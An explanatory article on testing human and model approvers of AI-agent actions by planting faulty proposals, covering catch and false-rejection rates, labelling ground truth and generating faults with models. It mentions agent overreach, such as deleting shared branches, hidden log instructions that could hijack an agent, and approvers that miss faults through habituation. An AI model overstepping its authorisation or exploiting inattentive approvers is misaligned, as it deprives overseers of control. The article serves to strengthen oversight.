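# Using AI models to write realistic faulty proposals that test human approvers

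## What a planted faulty proposal is and what it measures

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools, which let it carry out a task in several steps, such as reading files, running commands, changing settings and sending messages. Where a wrong step could do damage, many organisations let the agent act only with permission. The agent proposes an action or plan before carrying it out, and an approver, usually a person but sometimes another model, accepts or rejects the proposal. A planted faulty proposal contains an error that testers deliberately added before the approver saw it. Because the testers know what the error is and where it is, they can count how often approvers reject such proposals. They do this to find out whether approvers are really checking, which is hard to learn in any other way.

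### What approval records leave open

Microsoft's *Run modes*, a help page for an agent that looks after systems in Microsoft's cloud, gives a typical proposal. The agent reports that an application is running slowly because of high memory use, proposes to restart it, warns of 30 to 60 seconds of downtime, and offers two buttons, Approve and Deny. Only administrators can approve. In "autonomous" mode, the agent restarts the application immediately and reports afterwards. Microsoft advises customers to start by requiring approval, watch the agent's recommendations for two to four weeks, and then switch to autonomous mode for the patterns they "consistently approve".

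That advice treats a run of approvals as evidence about the agent, which it is only if the administrator was reading. Suppose the log shows 98 approvals in every 100 proposals. Perhaps the agent got 98 right and the administrator rejected the two bad ones. Or perhaps the agent got ten wrong and the administrator, half asleep, rejected two at random. Let *e* be the share of proposals that are faulty, *c* the share of faulty ones that the approver rejects, and *f* the share of correct ones that the approver rejects. Then

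approval rate = (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*) + *e*(1 − *c*).

The log contains only the number on the left, not the three on the right. An approver who rejects 2% of all proposals without reading them (*c* = *f* = 0.02) produces a 98% approval rate whatever the agent's error rate is. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the coding agent Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, which is close to that rate.

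Changes in an approver's record over time can be hard to interpret. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compares the earlier and later reviews of each of 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and they commented 22% less in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first. Approvals of human-written code in the same repositories fell over the same months. Yu and colleagues lean towards habituation as the explanation, and they are probably right. But they had no direct measure of the quality of the agents' code, and the agents were updated during the study. If the code improved, reviewers were right to approve more of it with fewer comments.

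Other signs of attention are just as hard to interpret. In the same data, the typical wait for a review grew from 3.9 hours to 13.5, but this may only mean that requests sat longer in a queue. Asking approvers how sure they are doesn't establish whether they paid attention either. In the experiment reported in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent and were often highly confident while missing defects that produced no visible failure.

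Whether an approver checks a decision or just clicks to approve it can also matter in law. *Meaningful human involvement*, from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes a hiring manager who signs off the rejection of every applicant with a low automated score. The ICO says the manager has "rubber-stamped" the rejections, and they count as solely automated decisions even though a person approved them.

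### A checkout outage and four bad fixes

For example, an online shop might run its checkout service, the program that takes payment, separately in three regions. The shop installs a new release in all three, and payments start to fail in Europe because the release mishandles a card provider that only European customers use. Checkout still works in the other two regions. An operations agent investigates and submits a proposal to the engineer on duty. The correct proposal pauses new payments in Europe, so that the shop charges nobody twice, and then rolls back the release there by reinstalling the previous version.

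Here are four faulty versions of the proposal. The agent could propose rolling back the shopping-cart service, which also received a new release that day. It could propose rolling back checkout in all three regions at once, which would interrupt sales where nothing was wrong. It could propose restarting the database, citing log entries from an outage the week before. Or it could name the right release and region but leave out the pause in payments.

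The engineer needs different information to catch each of these faults. The regions are visible in the command. The wrong service is easy to spot for anyone who remembers which one is failing. The only sign that the logs are stale is their date, if the proposal includes one, and only someone who knows the procedure would notice the missing pause. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) draw a similar distinction for actions that break a user's rules. Some violations are evident from the proposed action itself, while others become apparent only when the approver relates it to what the agent did several steps earlier. An engineer might therefore reject nearly every all-regions rollback and approve nearly every stale-log fix. Any single figure for the share of faults the engineer catches depends on the fault mix, the proportions in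 which the different types occur.

### Catch trials and the two rates

In a catch trial, the testers show the engineer one of the faulty versions among ordinary proposals, without announcing it, and record the decision. If the engineer approves it, the test software must discard the command before it reaches the shop. The testers know the ground truth, which is the verified fact of whether a proposal is faulty, and where.

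In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework written for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) recommend trials of this kind as a test of human oversight. They note that the correct outcome of a constructed case is "known by design". When testers replay something from an agent's past work, someone with enough time and resources must first establish the right answer, which the testers then compare with what overseers catch under a normal load. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) contrasts a reviewer interrupted five times a day with one interrupted five hundred times, who by the three-hundredth routine request is primed to keep clicking. A reviewer's results under a light load are therefore a poor guide to how the same person will perform under a heavy one.

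The idea goes by several names. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, call the planted errors canaries and suggest that a missed one could trigger a break, a rotation or retraining. The ICO's *Human review* lists "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information among its options for organisations. In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, the consultant Leigh Coney suggests that companies inject errors periodically and share the results, anonymously, with the whole team. One miss proves little about one person, since careful people miss things too. What testers want is a rate over many trials, and they need two of them:

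catch rate = faulty proposals rejected ÷ faulty proposals shown

false rejection rate = correct proposals rejected ÷ correct proposals shown

An engineer who rejects every proposal has a perfect catch rate but is no use, because they also block the correct rollback. Hossain and colleagues therefore reported approval rates for both faulty and sound proposals. They had 80 volunteers judge twelve proposals each, half of which broke a restriction the user had set. Each volunteer saw one of four displays, ranging from a short description of the action to a summary of its combined consequences. The table converts their approval figures into rejections and compares them with three imaginary approvers.

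| Approver | Catch rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects everything | 100% | 100% |
| Approves everything | 0% | 0% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% |
| Volunteers, short description only | 45.0% | 8.3% |
| Volunteers, exact details of the action | 56.7% | 10.0% |
| Volunteers, details, user's restriction and full event log | 67.5% | 12.5% |
| Volunteers, same facts organised by consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% |

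The volunteers who saw a short description told good proposals from bad better than a coin flip would, even though the coin has a higher catch rate. They rejected bad proposals more than five times as often as good ones, while a coin rejects both equally often. Rejection rates for both good and bad proposals rise from one display to the next, so part of the improvement in catch rate could come from a greater readiness to reject proposals. That can't explain all of it, because the gap between the two rates widens from about 37 points to about 62. The improvement from the event log to the organised summary is the least certain, since the range of plausible differences in catch rate still included zero after adjustment.

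The second column matters more in practice than it appears to in the table. Suppose the shop's agent submits 100 proposals and five are faulty. An approver with the rates in the bottom row would reject about four of the faulty proposals and thirteen or fourteen of the 95 correct ones. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm a bad rollback does compared with a longer outage.

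### Mistake, overreach and attack

The all-regions rollback could be a mistake, overreach or a deliberate attack. It is a mistake if the agent mistook a shared setting for a purely European one. It is overreach if the engineer asked for a fix in Europe and the agent added the other regions as a precaution, because overreach is any action beyond the agent's authority, even a harmless one. It is an attack if someone who wants to take the whole shop offline hid instructions in a log file that the agent reads.

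Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* divides dangerous actions by agents in much the same way, but it separates attacks in which outsiders hijack the agent with planted text from those in which the model pursues a goal of its own. Its examples of overreach come from the company's incident log. In one, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches (lines of development in a code project), and the agent deleted branches on the shared server, which the user may not have intended.

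A mistake, an overreach and an attack can all put the same command on the engineer's screen, but the engineer needs different knowledge to reject each one. The engineer can catch a mistake by comparing the proposal with the state of the system, but catching overreach requires recalling what somebody authorised, which seems to be a separate difficulty. Anthropic tested an automated approver on 52 real cases of overreach, and it let 17% of them through. In most of the misses that the company examined, the approver had correctly identified the danger but misjudged whether the user's consent covered the action. An attack adds a further problem because its author may shape the proposal to look sound. AI control evaluations, which test whether safeguards hold against a model that may be working against its operators, also insert attacks to see whether reviewers notice them.

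A natural error is one that an agent makes in ordinary work, without anyone asking it to. It can be a mistake or overreach. A test built from attacks could therefore show accurately how the engineer copes with sabotage but be misleading about how they cope with everyday work.

### From radar screens to baggage scanners

Testing people with artificial faults is much older than AI agents. At the start of the 1970s Gerald Weinberg, who wrote about the psychology of programming, proposed hiding random errors in a program and keeping a secret record of where they were. The share that the programmer found would indicate how well the programmer was finding the real errors. Weinberg took the idea from radar surveillance, where operators watched a screen for hours waiting for very rare events. Artificial aircraft kept them alert and provided a running measure of each operator's performance. Software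 engineers soon used planted bugs to estimate how many real ones remained. They later automated the planting in mutation testing, where a tool makes small changes to a program and counts how many the program's own tests detect.

Airports test their baggage screeners in a similar way. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, describe X-ray machines that project a fictional gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's cabin bag. In their study, the ratio was one to fifty bags. A screener who reports the projected weapon in time scores a hit, and a message on the screen reveals any miss. Among 333 screeners, the rate of alarms on bags without a projected weapon ranged from 0% to 19%, a spread that hit rates alone would not have shown. Those alarms were not all false, since a bag might hold a real weapon, and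 the machine counted correct alarms on real weapons together with false ones. For hold baggage, the machines could also show bags already known to be harmless, which gave a proper false alarm rate.

The same problem arises in the shop's approval queue. When the engineer rejects an ordinary proposal, the agent may really have been wrong. To measure the false rejection rate, testers therefore have to include proposals they have verified as correct alongside the faulty ones.

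In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) cite as precedents the airport projections and the rule that clinical laboratories must process samples whose results the testers know but the laboratory does not. For decisions that AI companies reserve for humans, such as approving a large training run, they want the companies to report the share of deliberately flawed agent proposals that staff override. They also looked for tests of the human reviewers who back up these companies' automated monitors, and found no published test comparable to those of the monitors themselves.

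Weinberg conceded that artificial bugs simulate real bugs less well than an artificial signal simulates an aircraft on a radar screen. Agents' proposals, like bugs, are harder to simulate than radar signals. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that research agents are likely to make errors unlike human ones, and that reviewers may struggle to spot them. If that is also true of agents doing operations work, the faults a human tester thinks up may be the wrong ones to test with. A model can write the faults instead, but a model told to write a faulty rollback is doing a different task from one that makes a mistake while trying to write a correct rollback. The engineer's catch rate on planted faults is a guide to how well they would catch faults that cause real outages only to the extent that the two tasks produce similar proposals.

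## How to establish that a proposal is really faulty

Testers can mislabel their own proposals. A fault they planted may be harmless, and a proposal they labeled correct may contain an error nobody noticed. Both mistakes can make an approver look worse than they are. Suppose the engineer at the shop rejects 90% of the proposals that are really faulty and 10% of those that are really correct. If a fifth of the planted faults are harmless, the engineer will rightly approve most of those proposals, and the measured catch rate falls to 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10% = 74%. If a tenth of the proposals labeled correct are actually faulty, the measured false rejection rate rises to 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 90% = 18%, nearly double the true rate.

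A planted fault is usable only if it changes the outcome, the approver could detect it from what they see, and nothing else in the proposal is wrong.

### Harmless, invisible and accidental faults

A proposal might pause payments in Europe, roll back the release there, and then restart the checkout service before payments resume. The restart is needless, but it takes under a minute and no payments are running. An engineer who approves the proposal has missed nothing that matters, and rejecting it would prolong the outage. The restart would be a real fault if it made the shop break a promise to restore payments within fifteen minutes. Testers therefore have to write down what counts as a good outcome before they plant a fault. For overreach, which can be harmless, they also have to write down the limits of what the engineer authorised. Any count of approved overreach, such as the one in *Do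 User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), depends on such limits.

Harmless errors get into test material easily. For *FindTheFlaws* (2025), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues had a model insert errors into mathematics and science solutions written by experts. Of the 95 corrupted solutions they kept, four still reached the right answer.

Whether a fault is detectable depends on what the approver sees. A careful engineer can catch the stale-log fix if the log entries appear with their dates. If the agent writes only that the logs show a database problem, the engineer can catch it only if there is time to open the logs. Zhao, Li and colleagues note in *CatchBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods of auditing agents, that a thin record and a weak auditor produce the same low score. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined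 184 recorded failures and concluded that in at least 21% of them, developers couldn't reliably find the cause from the agents' outputs alone. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, some of the violations that volunteers approved from a short description alone may also have been impossible to catch.

An organisation may still want to include undetectable faults, because they show what information its approval screen leaves out, but it should count them separately. To identify them, testers can give each proposal to a second engineer who sees only what the approver will see, but has plenty of time and knows that something is wrong. If that engineer can't find the fault, an approver's failure to find it isn't evidence of inattention.

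Planting can also leave marks that make a fault too easy to find. Zhao and colleagues altered records of real agent runs by redirecting or removing a link between steps, and a check for the broken pattern found every altered link without any grasp of what had gone wrong. They require a planted fault to pass five tests:

- it corresponds to a documented kind of failure
- no method can find it trivially from the way the testers made it
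- altered and unaltered runs look alike overall
- the label does not depend on the detector under test
- people confirm that the fault is real

Zhao and colleagues made two sets of planted faults. Neither set passed all five checks, and they gave neither any weight as evidence. In the shop, such a mark might be that every faulty proposal is a paragraph longer than the correct ones.

The last condition is that the planted fault is the only one. Suppose the testers plant an unnecessary rollback in two regions by proposing to roll back all three, but accidentally leave out the pause in payments. If the engineer rejects the proposal because of the missing pause, the testers record a catch without learning whether the engineer would notice the unnecessary rollback. The correct proposal they started from might also contain an accidental error. For example, if the shop changed its payments database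 that morning and the previous release can't read the new format, even the "correct" rollback would fail. An engineer who rejects it for that reason is right, but the testers record a false rejection.

Errors in supposedly correct material can be very common. Recchia and colleagues collected 648 explanations by GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, that gave the right verdict on whether a program worked. Programmers found problems with the reasoning in 323 of them.

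### The decisive error

One fault can have several symptoms. An agent that reads the wrong logs will probably name the wrong cause and propose the wrong command. Researchers who study agent failures deal with this by looking for the single correction that would have made the task succeed.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gave a formal definition, here simplified to one agent. Let τ be the sequence of steps the agent takes, and let Z(τ) be 1 if the task fails and 0 if it succeeds. Replace the mistaken action at step *t* with a correct one, keep the earlier steps, and adjust the later steps so that they are correct too. Call the result τ(*t*). Step *t* is a decisive error if

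Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(*t*)) = 0.

If several steps qualify, Zhang and colleagues take the earliest. *CORRECT* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) likewise defines this step as the earliest one whose correction turns failure into success.

Here is a five-step plan for the checkout outage that would leave European payments broken.

| Step | The agent's plan | Correct step | Result of replacing this step |
|---|---|---|---|
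| 1 | Identify checkout in Europe as the failing service | Same | Nothing to replace |
| 2 | Read last week's log and blame the database | Read today's log and blame the new release | Success, because a rollback follows |
| 3 | Pause payments in Europe | Same | Nothing to replace |
| 4 | Restart the database | Roll back the release in Europe | Success |
| 5 | Resume payments without a trial payment | Make a trial payment first | Failure, because the bad release is still running |

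Steps 2 and 4 both qualify, so the decisive error is the earlier one, reading the wrong log in step 2. Skipping the trial payment is bad practice but not decisive, because a trial would have revealed the problem without fixing it. An engineer who objected to the database restart in step 4 would also be right, even though the labeled error is step 2.

When two errors are each enough to cause failure, the definition counts neither as decisive. Suppose the agent pauses payments in the wrong region at step 3 and rolls back the shopping cart at step 4. Correcting only the pause leaves checkout broken, and correcting only the rollback restores payments after some customers have paid twice. If everything else stays as it was, neither correction rescues the plan. Zhang and colleagues avoid that result by assuming that the later steps become correct, but then step 3 is decisive only because it comes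 first, and the label omits the rollback of the wrong service. *EmbodiedLab* (2026), a benchmark in which agents carry out laboratory measurements, similarly selects the earliest cause that is enough for failure on its own and ignores errors the agent corrected. That is reasonable for tallying causes, but for a catch trial it's safer to discard a plan with two such errors, or at least to list both in the answer key.

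Omissions are also awkward, because there may be no wrong action to replace. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, checked 596 failures by agents doing simulated customer service. Only 66 contained a step that demonstrably made the goal unreachable. In the others, the agent stopped while success was still possible, and the point where it stopped was labeled by convention as the failure. With labels like these, always choosing the last step matches the label 67% to 96% of the time across the datasets they examined. For the rollback without a pause, the testers would do better to record "no pause before the rollback" than a step number.

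Chen and colleagues hold that a mistake isn't decisive if a later checker was supposed to catch it, and they assign the failure to the checker's step instead. By that rule, whenever the shop's engineer approved a bad rollback, the approval would be the decisive error. Testers need to know whether the proposal was already faulty before anyone approved it, so the rule doesn't suit them, though it may be a fair way to investigate an accident.

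Finally, a bad plan can succeed by luck. Suppose the agent restarts the database based on last week's logs, and a minute later the card provider happens to make a change that gets payments working again. Z is 0, so by the definition there is no error, yet the engineer should have rejected the plan. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated 54 successful runs by teams of agents on web tasks, three times each under the same settings, and 85 of the 162 repeats failed. In another case, an agent team gave the accepted answer to a question about snowfall in Chicago but admitted that it had relied on general historical patterns rather than the required records. A single successful run is therefore weak evidence that a proposal is correct, and testers should ask how often it would succeed.

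### Running the proposal

The most direct check is to carry out the proposal where it can do no damage. The shop could build a copy of its checkout service with a simulated card provider, reproduce the outage, and run both the correct and the faulty versions. Recchia and colleagues did the equivalent for computer programs. After GPT-4 inserted a subtle bug into each program, they ran it on its original test cases and kept only the programs that failed.

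Tests can establish that a proposal is faulty only if the tests themselves are good. *GateTruth* (Bhadra, 2026) uses mutation testing to audit the tests for chip designs. Bad tests can produce false findings. In *RTLReviewBench* (2026), most models seemed to have a blind spot for one group of chip bugs until an audit showed that the tests were at fault. The shop can easily check its own tests by confirming that the known correct rollback passes and that doing nothing fails.

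A simulation shows that the whole proposal fails, but not which step is responsible. To find that step, testers can replay the episode with one step changed. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, October 2026) is a benchmark built on this idea. Its agents work in the simulated back office of an online retailer, where they issue refunds, handle product recalls and correct stock records. Software compares the final state with the required one, down to the cent for refunds.

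When an agent fails, a second model reads the full record and names one step and one replacement action. The software restores the exact state before that step, checking that every earlier observation comes out identical, and carries out the replacement. The original agent then continues alone, five times over. The software also repeats the agent's original action at the same step five times, as a placebo. The score, called causal repair, is

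success rate after the replacement − success rate after the original action.

The placebo matters because agents often recover without help. When Canale and Soulis replayed the original action at a randomly chosen step, the agent then succeeded 27.7% of the time. Without the subtraction, a useless diagnosis would have been credited with those recoveries. They had also selected only stable failures, in which the agent failed at least two of three fresh attempts and succeeded in no more than 20% of restarts from its first irreversible action.

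On the 62 failures that remained, the 13 models Canale and Soulis tested scored between 32.3 and 51.3 points. The differences between models were too uncertain to rank them. Every model failed to repair the same five failures, and Canale and Soulis suggest that some failures combine several independent mistakes. Always picking the last step worked poorly here. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 45.2 points when it could choose any step and 28.1 when it had to choose the last.

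To check that a planted fault is real, testers can replay the correct plan several times, replay it again with the faulty step inserted, and keep the fault only if the success rate drops sharply. Five replays are rather few, because a plan that succeeds only 55% of the time would still succeed all five times in about one set of five out of twenty.

Replay has two limits. First, it finds a step where a change helps, but the problem may have started at a different step. In an example from Canale and Soulis, an agent skips the refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40, and a correction at either step can work. Second, their simulated office returns to an earlier state perfectly, but a real shop connected to outside companies won't. Luan and colleagues rebuilt the early part of real agent runs from logs and then let the agents continue. The same failure came back 81% of the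 time, compared with 68% when they reran the whole task. In one case, an outside website that had responded normally in the original run returned an error in the replay.

### Asking experts

Many proposals can't be run, and no simulation can establish whether a reasonable engineer would have seen the fault, so people have to do this checking. *FindTheFlaws* is a useful guide to how much checking is involved, because it has five datasets whose makers checked the flaws in different ways.

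| Dataset | Origin of the flaws | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified TheoremQA (mathematics, science) | GPT-4 corrupted expert solutions | The researchers reviewed and revised each one | 95 of 187 questions kept |
| Adversarial MedQA (medicine) | GPT-4's own mistakes on questions chosen to be hard for it | Two clinicians per question | 222 of 319 questions rated reliable |
| CELS (law, surgery, the constructed language Lojban) | Models argued for both the right and the wrong answer | Two or three experts per sentence | Experts agreed on 80–84% of sentences |
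| GPQA Diamond Plus (graduate science) | GPT-4 drafted deceptive solutions | Experts revised 165 drafts and accepted 33 | 191 of 198 questions rated reliable |
| Python650 (programming) | GPT-4 inserted bugs | Test cases, then two programmers per program | 32 disputes went to a computer scientist; 2 problems dropped |

Two experts who call most sentences fine will often agree by chance, so 80% agreement is less impressive than it sounds. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.66 for Lojban, 0.58 for surgery and between 0.51 and 0.53 for pairs of lawyers. Recchia and colleagues left disputed sentences out of their tests. This makes the labels more trustworthy, but it also removes borderline cases, which a real approval queue will contain in large numbers.

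The medical questions were harder still. The clinicians spent a median of 29 minutes on each, and for 97 of the 319 neither clinician chose the official answer. The researchers couldn't tell whether the question was too hard, the official answer was wrong, or British and American practice differed. Expectations may also have affected the judgments. Partway through, the researchers told the clinicians that the model did badly on this set. One clinician's agreement with the official answers then rose from 46% to 58%, while the others' did not change.

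Experts have even more trouble agreeing on where something went wrong. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), Kim and colleagues had three experts mark the faulty steps in 289 records of agents at work. The experts disagreed in up to about 60% of cases. Kim and colleagues attribute much of this disagreement to different ideas of what the agents should have done. In the checkout outage, one engineer might expect a rollback, while another would switch off the card provider and leave the release alone.

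A fault is easier to establish when the testers planted it, because their experts only need to confirm an error whose location they already know. Some ambiguity remains, though. When Recchia and colleagues gave a model the correct and flawed solutions side by side, the first error it identified matched the reference label in 93% of TheoremQA items but only 74% of GPQA items.

### Does a rejection count without the right reason?

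Suppose the engineer rejects the shopping-cart rollback with the comment "no changes during peak hours". The proposal was faulty, so the rejection counts towards the catch rate. But the engineer would have rejected the correct rollback for the same reason, and might approve the faulty one outside those hours.

Recchia and colleagues measured how often this happens when models are the reviewers. They asked models from 2024 and early 2025 to judge solutions and name the first error in the flawed ones. The results for GPQA Diamond Plus were as follows.

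| Reviewer | Flawed solutions rejected | Correct solutions rejected | Actual flaw named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96% | 62% | 53% |
| o3-mini | 96% | 45% | 62% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 92% | 42% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 34% | 41% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68% | 46% | 31% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet ties for the best reviewer if only rejections are counted, but it named the actual flaw only about half the time and also rejected most of the correct solutions. Similarly, programmers who reviewed GPT-4's explanations of code rejected 92% of the flawed ones but gave the same reason as the reference expert for only 60%.

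The reason an approver gives for a rejection also affects what the agent does next. An agent that is told its logs are a week old can read the right ones, whereas an agent that is only told "no" may propose another version of the same mistake. *ReplayRCA* provides some evidence on this from a second experiment, in which models watched runs in progress and could replace one irreversible action before it took effect. GPT-6.1 Sol intervened in all 62 runs that were heading for failure and in only 3 of 25 that were going well, but its interventions raised the success rate on the failing runs by only 31 percentage points.

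There is still a good case for counting any rejection, whatever the reason given. If the engineer blocks a bad rollback for a poor reason, it still never reaches the shop. Engineers may sense during an outage that a plan is wrong before they can explain why, and requiring written reasons could make them more careful than usual. Somebody also has to judge whether the stated reason matches the planted fault. In *FindTheFlaws* a Claude model did this, and Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that it may have favoured certain ways of describing an error. They also warn that some of the gap among the programmers may come from experts describing the same problem differently.

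Lucky rejections can be estimated without asking for reasons. Suppose an approver really notices a share *n* of the faults and rejects the remaining faulty proposals at the same rate, *f*, as correct ones. The catch rate is then *c* = *n* + (1 − *n*)*f*, which gives

*n* = (*c* − *f*) ÷ (1 − *f*).

In the table, *n* is about 92% for o3-mini, which named only 62% of the flaws, and 62% for GPT-4o, which named 41%. If the assumption is roughly right, many of the rejections that didn't give the right reason were not luck. The models may have worked out the answer themselves and seen that the solution disagreed, without finding the faulty line. Similarly, an engineer who knows that the new release caused the outage can reject a database restart without noticing the dates on the logs.

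That engineer deserves credit, so the answer key should include any true explanation of why the proposal would fail, such as "the database isn't the problem". With a key that broad, it makes sense to count a rejection as catching the planted fault only when the engineer's reason matches the key. Testers should also report the rate of rejections for any reason, which measures how many bad actions the approval step blocks. The reasons also help testers check whether they labeled the proposals correctly. If an engineer rejects the "correct" rollback because the old release can't read the new database format, the testers should check that claim before they record a false rejection.

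## How models are used to produce faulty proposals

An engineer can write ten faulty rollback proposals by hand in an afternoon, but ten are too few to measure the catch rate precisely. If the true rate is 70%, a test with ten planted faults could easily give a result from 40% to 90%, while a test with 200 would usually give one between 64% and 76%. The engineers on duty would also start to recognise the same ten proposals after a few weeks. Models can produce hundreds, and researchers have developed several methods for this. Most of these researchers wanted to train or test other models, so applying their methods to an approval queue takes some extrapolation.

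The methods differ mainly in who chooses the fault. Testers choose it themselves when they swap one value in a command, but leave it to chance when they give an agent a genuine task and wait for it to make a mistake.

### Swapping one value in a correct action

In the simplest method, the testers take an action that an agent has proposed correctly and replace one value with another that the software will accept, so no model has to write anything wrong. In the checkout outage, the agent's command rolls back the new release in Europe, and the testers change "Europe" to "Asia". The command still runs, but it interrupts a region where checkout was working and leaves Europe broken.

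Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, used such swaps to find out how much damage one wrong value does. The agents answered questions and did small tasks with simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools. A program altered each agent's first tool call before it ran. For example, it replaced London with Manchester in a request for the weather. In other tasks it substituted another patient's number, a related drug or a date 180 days away. The agent then saw the result of the altered call and carried on. Gurram compared each altered run with an unaltered run of the same task by the same model, which gave 1,085 pairs across seven models.

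The swaps raised the share of runs that ended wrong from 52.4% to 74.5%, but many did no lasting harm. Of the 516 tasks that the models got right when left alone, 286 went wrong after the swap and 230 still came out right. Some swaps could have no effect because the model never ran a tool. Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model, wrote a final answer without waiting for any data in 165 of its 175 altered runs. But even among the 277 of the 516 tasks where the altered call ran without errors, 91 came out right. Chance also affected the results, since in 47 pairs of runs only the unaltered run went wrong.

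In an approval test the agent has no later steps in which to recover, because the engineer judges the proposal as it stands. A swap can still be harmless, so the testers should run the altered proposal in their copy of the shop where they can. Having a model judge the proposal may not be enough. Gurram's checking program, which recalculated what the correct calls would have returned, measured a 22-point increase in errors. When Gurram had three models mark the same 1,085 pairs by majority vote, the measured increase was 2.5 points. The models were comparing answers with reference texts that described the task but didn't contain the right answer.

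Swaps have another weakness, which matters more when a person approves the agent's actions than it did for Gurram, whose agents had no approver. The value changes after the agent has written its explanation, so the shop's engineer would read several sentences about a failure in Europe, followed by a command that rolls back Asia. Anyone who compares the two will catch the fault without knowing anything about the outage. An agent that had mistaken Asia for the failing region would probably have named Asia in both places. Swaps are therefore a good way to test whether engineers read the command, but a poor way to test whether they can spot a plan that is consistent but wrong.

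### Asking a model to insert an error

To get a fault that appears in both the command and its explanation, testers can give a model the correct proposal and ask for a wrong version. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this on a large scale in *FormalRx*, using translations of theorems from ordinary language into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. A translation can be valid Lean and still state the wrong theorem.

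Wang and colleagues read about 2,000 faulty translations and sorted the errors into 28 types. Some are errors anyone could make in stating a theorem, such as leaving out a premise or confusing "and" with "or". Others come from Lean's conventions, such as evaluating 3 − 5 as 0 for natural numbers. They then collected 17,825 correct translations and gave them to Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025. For each translation, the model identified which of the 28 types could apply, wrote a faulty version for each of those types, and recorded the error's type and location with an explanation. In one faulty version, a theorem about the product of two functions became a theorem about their sum.

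This produced 70,832 candidates, about four for each original. Wang and colleagues put them through two filters:

- Lean had to accept the statement. This removed 14,159 candidates and left 56,673. Most of the failures had little to do with the planted error. Some statements used notation that newer versions of Lean had dropped, and others clashed with definitions in Lean's mathematical library.
- Claude Sonnet 4 then compared each faulty version with its original and classified the error afresh. This removed another 4,152 candidates that didn't receive a stable and unambiguous type, leaving 52,521.

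These checks are weaker than they appear from the numbers. Lean's acceptance shows only that a statement is well formed, and the second opinion came from the same model that had written the errors. Lean experts reviewed a sample of 240 insertions and judged 188 (78%) successful, meaning that the model had picked a suitable error type and really introduced that error. A separate inspection of 200 items found the right label on 196, but whether the final label fits is an easier test. Testers who copy the method can expect to discard perhaps a fifth of what the model first writes.

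At the shop, the list of fault types might contain "wrong service", "scope too wide", "out-of-date evidence" and "missing precaution". Each could be introduced into the correct rollback proposal, so the model would write four complete faulty proposals. In the one with out-of-date evidence, it would quote last week's log entries, blame the database and propose a restart. Every sentence would support the wrong conclusion, so the engineer couldn't catch the fault by comparing the explanation with the command.

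A list also lets testers easily set the fault mix, for example by ordering fifty faults of one type and five of another. A mix left to the model is poor evidence of how often each fault occurs in practice. In *FormalRx*, missing premises make up 13.8% of the errors, and the rarest type has only 58 examples. The model wrote a version for every error type that could apply, so the number of missing premises depends largely on how many theorems had a premise to remove. Wang and colleagues say that the proportions reflect how often the errors occur naturally, but human translators or other models might forget premises much more or less often.

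A program can make simple edits without a model, such as changing a constant or negating an equation. Wang and colleagues used six kinds of these mechanical edits to make a second set of faulty translations from the same originals. They trained an error detector on each set and tested both on errors that Claude had written. The detector trained on mechanical edits found only 5.3% of them, while the one trained on model-written errors found 84%. The two kinds of error clearly differ greatly for the purpose of detection, but the comparison favours the second detector because it was trained on the same kind of error that was in the test.

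The better detector did worse on naturally occurring errors, finding 65% of them in a separate collection of translations. Differences in the mathematics may explain part of the drop, but it is still a reason not to assume that model-written errors can stand in for natural ones.

### Breaking a claim instead of choosing a type

A list limits the test to errors that someone has already thought of. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) does not use one. The researchers took 623 papers accepted by a leading machine learning conference and had a model identify the claims each paper depended on. For each claim, the model then rewrote one or more passages so that the claim no longer held. The researchers did this once with OpenAI's GPT-5 and once with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Early trials produced many superficial errors, so they changed the instructions to require a conceptual error that a reader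 could detect from the text alone. The models occasionally refused to write false science, and the researchers discarded those cases.

The correct checkout proposal depends on claims too: only Europe is failing, the new release is the cause, and no customer will pay twice. A model might make the last claim false by moving the pause in payments from before the rollback to after it. The proposal would then contain every step on the engineer's checklist, but in the wrong order. The model can produce this fault even though "wrong order" wasn't on the shop's list of types. But the testers now have to read each proposal to find out what type of fault it contains, and they can no longer request a particular mix of types.

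Most of the errors in *FLAWS* didn't survive the filters.

| Errors remaining | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the model | 9,154 | 4,025 |
| After removing invalid errors | 9,105 | 4,008 |
| After removing easy errors | 632 | 1,560 |
| After removing papers that would not convert to PDF | 468 | 1,287 |
| Final set, one error per paper | 265 | 448 |

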